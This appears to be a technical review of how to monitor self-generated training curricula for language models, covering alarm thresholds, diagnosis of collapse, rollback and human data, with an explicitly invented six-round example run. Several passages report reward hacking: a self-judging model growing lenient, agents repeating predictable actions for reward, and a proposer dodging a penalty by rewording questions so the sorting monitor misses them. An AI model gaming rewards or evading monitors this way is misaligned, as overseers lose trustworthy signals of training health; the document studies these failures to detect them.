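*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) uses one model to both write responses and judge them. Its average score can rise because the responses improve or because the judge becomes more lenient, and the training objective rewards both equally. Without extra safeguards, the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell by about 19 points over 400 steps.

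Training on a reward can also distort measures closely related to it. R-Zero penalises questions that share wording, and Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, tracked the diversity of two-word sequences in R-Zero's questions. Diversity fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps, then rose again as the questions became much longer. Longer questions contain more different word pairs, so the recovery did not mean that the problems had become more varied.

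Filters and checkpoint selection cause similar problems. If the gate rejects every question with a similarity above 0.8 to an earlier one, the share of such questions in the pool is always zero, so the monitor has to measure the proposals before filtering.

*S-BGM* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, illustrates the choice between using a measure to control training and keeping it for monitoring. It sorts questions by problem type and by the solver's agreement rate, then measures how widely they spread over the combinations. In five rounds of R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base, both the problem types and the agreement rates became more concentrated, and the solver's performance rose and then fell. The preprint compares these distributions only between the start and the fifth round, so it does not show whether the concentration came before the decline. The method shrinks the updates of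 both models whenever the spread drops below a slowly falling target. That may stabilise training, but a steady spread is then no longer independent evidence that the run is healthy. In a run that does not use the spread for control, the same two-way count would be a good addition to the histograms and takes little computation.

### Setting thresholds

The simplest baseline for a measure is its average over the first two rounds. If each round's reading has a standard error of s, the difference between a new reading and a baseline of b rounds has a standard error of

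s × √(1 + 1/b)

which is 1.22s for two rounds. A threshold 1.64 of these standard errors from the baseline, in the harmful direction, gives a false alarm in 5% of rounds.

A false-alarm rate of 5% per measure per round is too high when many measures are in use. With eight independent measures, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, in one round and 98% over ten rounds. The next table compares two ways to reduce false alarms and gives each one's chance of detecting a lasting shift of three standard errors in one measure.

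| Rule | False alarms per round, eight measures | Chance of detecting the shift |
|---|---|---|
| One breach of a 5% threshold | 34% | 91% in the first round |
| One breach of a 0.6% threshold | 5% | 69% in the first round, 91% by the second |
| Two consecutive breaches of a 5% threshold | 2% | 83% by the second round |

Requiring two consecutive breaches removes most false alarms but delays real alarms by one round. The 2% false-alarm rate assumes an exact baseline. If the baseline comes from only two rounds and happens to be too favourable, every later reading looks worse than it should, and the rate rises to about 6%. Overlapping measures, such as average similarity and spread, produce fewer separate false alarms than independent ones, but a breach in both is weaker confirmation of a real problem.

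When each round may do more damage, it is best to respond to a first breach by repeating the measurement on a fresh sample from the same round before training continues. If the second reading is normal, the first was probably sampling error. If it is also a breach, the only false alarm left to rule out is a temporary fluctuation in the run itself. Some readings justify stopping training at once, such as a held-out score four standard errors below its best or the same final answer to most questions.

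The first rounds of a run may already be unhealthy. R-Zero's label accuracy had fallen by the second round, so a baseline averaged over the first two would have hidden part of the decline. Agreement rises and entropy falls even in healthy runs, so logs from an earlier run that went well are a better reference for these measures than the first rounds of the current run.

### Testing an alarm beforehand

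The easiest way to test alarm thresholds is to set them using logs from some past runs, then apply them unchanged to the rest, including healthy runs. The test should count missed collapses and false alarms, and record how many steps before each collapse the alarm went off.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, ran a test of this kind on agents that perform household tasks in a text simulation. The agents earned a small extra reward for predicting their next observation. Under GRPO, this led them to repeat predictable actions and eventually complete no tasks. Wang's alarm goes off only when entropy has declined, at least 95% of predictions are right, and episodes run to at least 95% of the maximum length. Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs. On three other collapsed runs, the alarm gave 73, 53 and 13 steps of warning. It raised at most one false alarm across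 eleven healthy runs.

Few alarms in this field have been tested as well, but three detections out of three are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rule that catches only 37% of collapses. The rule also detects only one kind of failure. It would have missed a collapse in another of Wang's runs, where an 8-billion-parameter model failed without its episodes reaching the length limit. A self-generated curriculum needs its own replay test, ideally with more runs. Even ten healthy runs without a false alarm are compatible, at the same confidence level, with a false-alarm rate of up to 26% per run.

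Planting faults in a small run tests the alarms on failures that old logs may not contain. One version trains normally for two rounds and then admits a fixed share of bad tasks, as Pu and colleagues did with invalid programs. Invalid tasks, wrong labels and reworded copies should be tested in separate runs, because different measures ought to respond to each. These runs show which alarms go off, after how many rounds, and whether the held-out score has already fallen by then. At least one run should use a share small enough to do little damage, such as 5%, because an alarm that responds only to heavy contamination comes too late.

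A similar test of the audit requires no training. If someone hides 20 tasks with known faults among the 200 and the judge finds 16, the judge's detection rate is 80%, with a standard error of 9 percentage points.

### Matching patterns to causes

A single measurement is rarely enough to identify a cause. The combinations below narrow down the possible causes, but each needs a confirming check because several faults can occur together.

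| Pattern | Likely cause | Confirming check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rises while audited accuracy falls | Solver is converging on wrong majority answers | Compare agreement on correctly and wrongly labelled questions | Stop, roll back, and change how the labels are made |
| Pass rates are steady while repetition rises | Proposer is rewriting a few problems | Compare 50 questions with their closest predecessors | Compare proposals with earlier rounds; restart the proposer |
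| Proposer's reward rises while the held-out score is flat | Difficulty comes from chance, length or ambiguity | Have a stronger solver make eight attempts per task | Repair the gate; restart the proposer from an earlier round |
| Admission share falls while the reward-accuracy gap stays small | Supply of new valid tasks is running out | Count how often the solver reuses old tasks | End the run or add new source material |
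| Admission share rises while the gap grows | Gate is passing invalid tasks | Rerun programs in separate processes | Stop, clean the pool, and roll back |
| Unanimous failures rise | Tasks are too hard, or the verifier rejects right answers | Read 20 rejected attempts | Lower the difficulty or repair the verifier |
| Wording diversity and question length rise together | Longer text is inflating the measure | Recalculate on samples with equal word counts | Limit the length; count problem types |
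| Score rises on generated tasks but falls on other domains | Training is narrowing the solver's abilities | Repeat the evaluation with identical settings | Return to the best checkpoint; broaden the tasks |

### An invented six-round run

The following run and all its numbers are invented. A team trains a 4-billion-parameter solver on math questions labeled by majority vote. Each round, the team tests the solver on 500 held-out problems, has a model sort 200 proposals by type, and audits 200 admitted tasks.

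| Round | Held-out score | Usable groups | "Smallest n" questions | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2 | 88% | 10% | 80% |
| 2 | 63.0 | 87% | 11% | 79% |
| 3 | 64.0 | 88% | 17% | 77% |
| 4 | 64.2 | 88% | 30% | 71% |
| 5 | 64.0 | 87% | 9% | 75% |
| 6 | 60.6 | 88% | 8% | 62% |

The first odd reading comes in round 3, when 17% of the proposals ask for the smallest n that makes some expression divisible by a number. The threshold, based on the first two rounds, is about 15%. The team sorts another 200 proposals and finds 18%, so sampling error probably doesn't explain the reading. Nothing else has changed, and the team lets training continue.

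In round 4 the share reaches 30%, a second breach, and label accuracy falls below its own threshold of about 74%. The team checks the audit for a connection between the two. Of the 60 "smallest n" questions in the sample, 31 have correct labels (52%), compared with 111 of the other 140 (79%). The difference is almost four times its standard error. The proposer has therefore found a type of question that splits the solver's votes and often gets a wrong label, although the held-out score has not yet fallen.

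The team chooses a repair over stopping here. It subtracts a penalty from the proposer's reward for every question that the sorting model assigns to this type. In round 5, the share of these questions drops to 9% and label accuracy partly recovers.

In round 6 the share is still low, but label accuracy is more than four standard errors below its baseline, and the held-out score is 3.6 points below its best. The solver now solves 22 problems that it missed in round 4 and misses 40 that it solved then, so the fall is about 2.3 times its standard error. Team members read 50 tasks and find that 21 ask for the *largest* n that fails a divisibility condition, which the sorting model classifies as a different type from "smallest n" questions. The proposer had learned to avoid the penalty on "smallest n" questions by posing the same problem in a form that the sorting model doesn't count.

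The team stops the run. The solvers from rounds 3, 4 and 5 have indistinguishable held-out scores, so the team returns to the round 3 solver, which trained before label accuracy crossed its threshold. It restarts the proposer from its untrained copy, which removes the learned behavior that caused the problem. The next attempt will compare the solution steps of new proposals with those from earlier rounds, monitor repetition with an unrelated embedding model, and include a few human-written examples in the proposer's prompt. The team reports the round 3 solver's score on a second benchmark that it did not use to choose the solver.

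### Evidence on stopping and rolling back

Stopping before the decline and keeping an earlier checkpoint preserves the run's gains. For instance, runs stopped by the rule in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* finished within a point of the best checkpoints on average. It is less certain that training can resume successfully from the saved checkpoint.

Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, studied this by training Qwen2.5 models on a fixed collection of programming problems with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO. In one run with the 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Lin then trained for 20 more steps from the checkpoints at steps 50, 100 and 150, and the success rates ended at 81%, 77% and zero, respectively. The averages over those 20 steps were much closer, at 27%, 31% and 24%, so the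 final readings probably fluctuate a great deal and exaggerate the contrast between checkpoints.

A larger experiment trained the model in ten consecutive stretches of up to 20 steps. Under the stopping rule, each stretch started from the previous stretch's best checkpoint and ran for three more steps than the previous stretch had taken to peak. The final success rate averaged 22.2% over three runs with the rule and 11.8% over five runs without it. With GRPO, it averaged 17.0% over three runs with the rule and 20.7% over five runs of ordinary training. Two of the three GRPO runs with the rule improved, but the other collapsed in its last stretch. Most self-generated curricula use GRPO, so these results only weakly support rolling back as a complete remedy.

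Repeating the same training from a good checkpoint can repeat the failure. In a shorter comparison on Python problems, always continuing from the best checkpoint ended at 0.4%, while continuing from the latest one ended at 24.2%. A rollback should therefore come with a change to whatever caused the decline.

Lin's results also show the risk of intervening too readily. An automatic gate that shortened or rejected training after an apparent collapse ended at 15.7%, compared with 22.5% for no intervention. The intervals overlap, but Lin attributes the lower score to the gate reacting too often to too little data. In the 20-step stretches, the decline typically began around step 17, so a gate that acted only at the end could not respond in time.

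Waiting for certainty is also risky, because a collapsed model may not recover after the cause is removed. Wang removed the faulty reward scaling 70 steps after a collapse, and the agent still failed every task at the next eleven evaluations. Phasing out the prediction reward while the agent was still improving led to a final success rate of 40.1%. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model that earned reward for agreeing with itself on multiple-choice questions. In some settings, a bonus for varied answers prevented collapse but could not reverse it at the same strength. Both experiments used fixed tasks, but they support saving a checkpoint at the first breach and acting before the held-out score falls far.

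### Evidence on stricter checks

The most direct evidence for tightening a gate is Pu and colleagues' leak experiment, in which the strictest gate gave the best accuracy. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested a stricter verifier on difficult mathematics problems in twelve matched pairs of Qwen3-4B runs. None of 204 evaluations drifted when the stricter verifier supplied the training reward, compared with 16 of 204 under the default verifier.

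The evaluations within a run are not independent, though. Under the strict verifier, final accuracy was 63.1% with the stricter reward and 52.0% with the default reward, and the difference came from two pairs of runs in which the default run had drifted. Under the default verifier, the stricter reward changed accuracy by only 0.8 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 3.6. The stricter check seems to have prevented an occasional large failure without harming ordinary runs.

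In a self-generated curriculum, a stricter gate also reduces the supply of tasks. Anyone who tightens it should check that enough different tasks remain.

### Evidence on adding a little human data

Yu and colleagues' method, R-Few, adds human-written examples to R-Zero's loop. They drew the examples from WebInstruct, a collection of about 232,000 questions from the web, using either 1% (roughly 2,300) or 5% (roughly 11,600). The proposer receives between zero and five of these examples, chosen at random, each time it writes a question. The solver trains on medium-difficulty questions, both human-written and generated, with extra weight on the human-written ones.

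The table gives averages over nine mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks. General-Reasoner trains on the whole of WebInstruct.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

R-Few beat R-Zero at both model sizes, and more human data improved results at each size. With the 8-billion-parameter model, over half of the three-point gain came from two small benchmarks, AMC and GPQA-Diamond, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Question length and wording diversity stayed stable in R-Few, unlike in R-Zero.

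The experiment does not separate the effects of the two uses of human data. Yu and colleagues report no run in which the solver trained on the human examples alone, or in which only the proposer saw them. When they left the proposer untrained but kept the rest of R-Few, the larger model's mathematics average fell from 71.0 to 68.0, close to R-Zero's 67.6. Training the proposer therefore mattered, but R-Few's advantage over R-Zero could come from better questions, from training the solver directly on human ones, or from both.

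Independent work has also confirmed only some of these results. Wei and colleagues retrained R-Zero and obtained averages of 47.9 and 53.8, close to the figures above, but for R-Few they reported the published scores rather than retraining it.

R-Few used human examples from the start, so its results support including them in a new run, but do not show that adding them later would reverse a decline.
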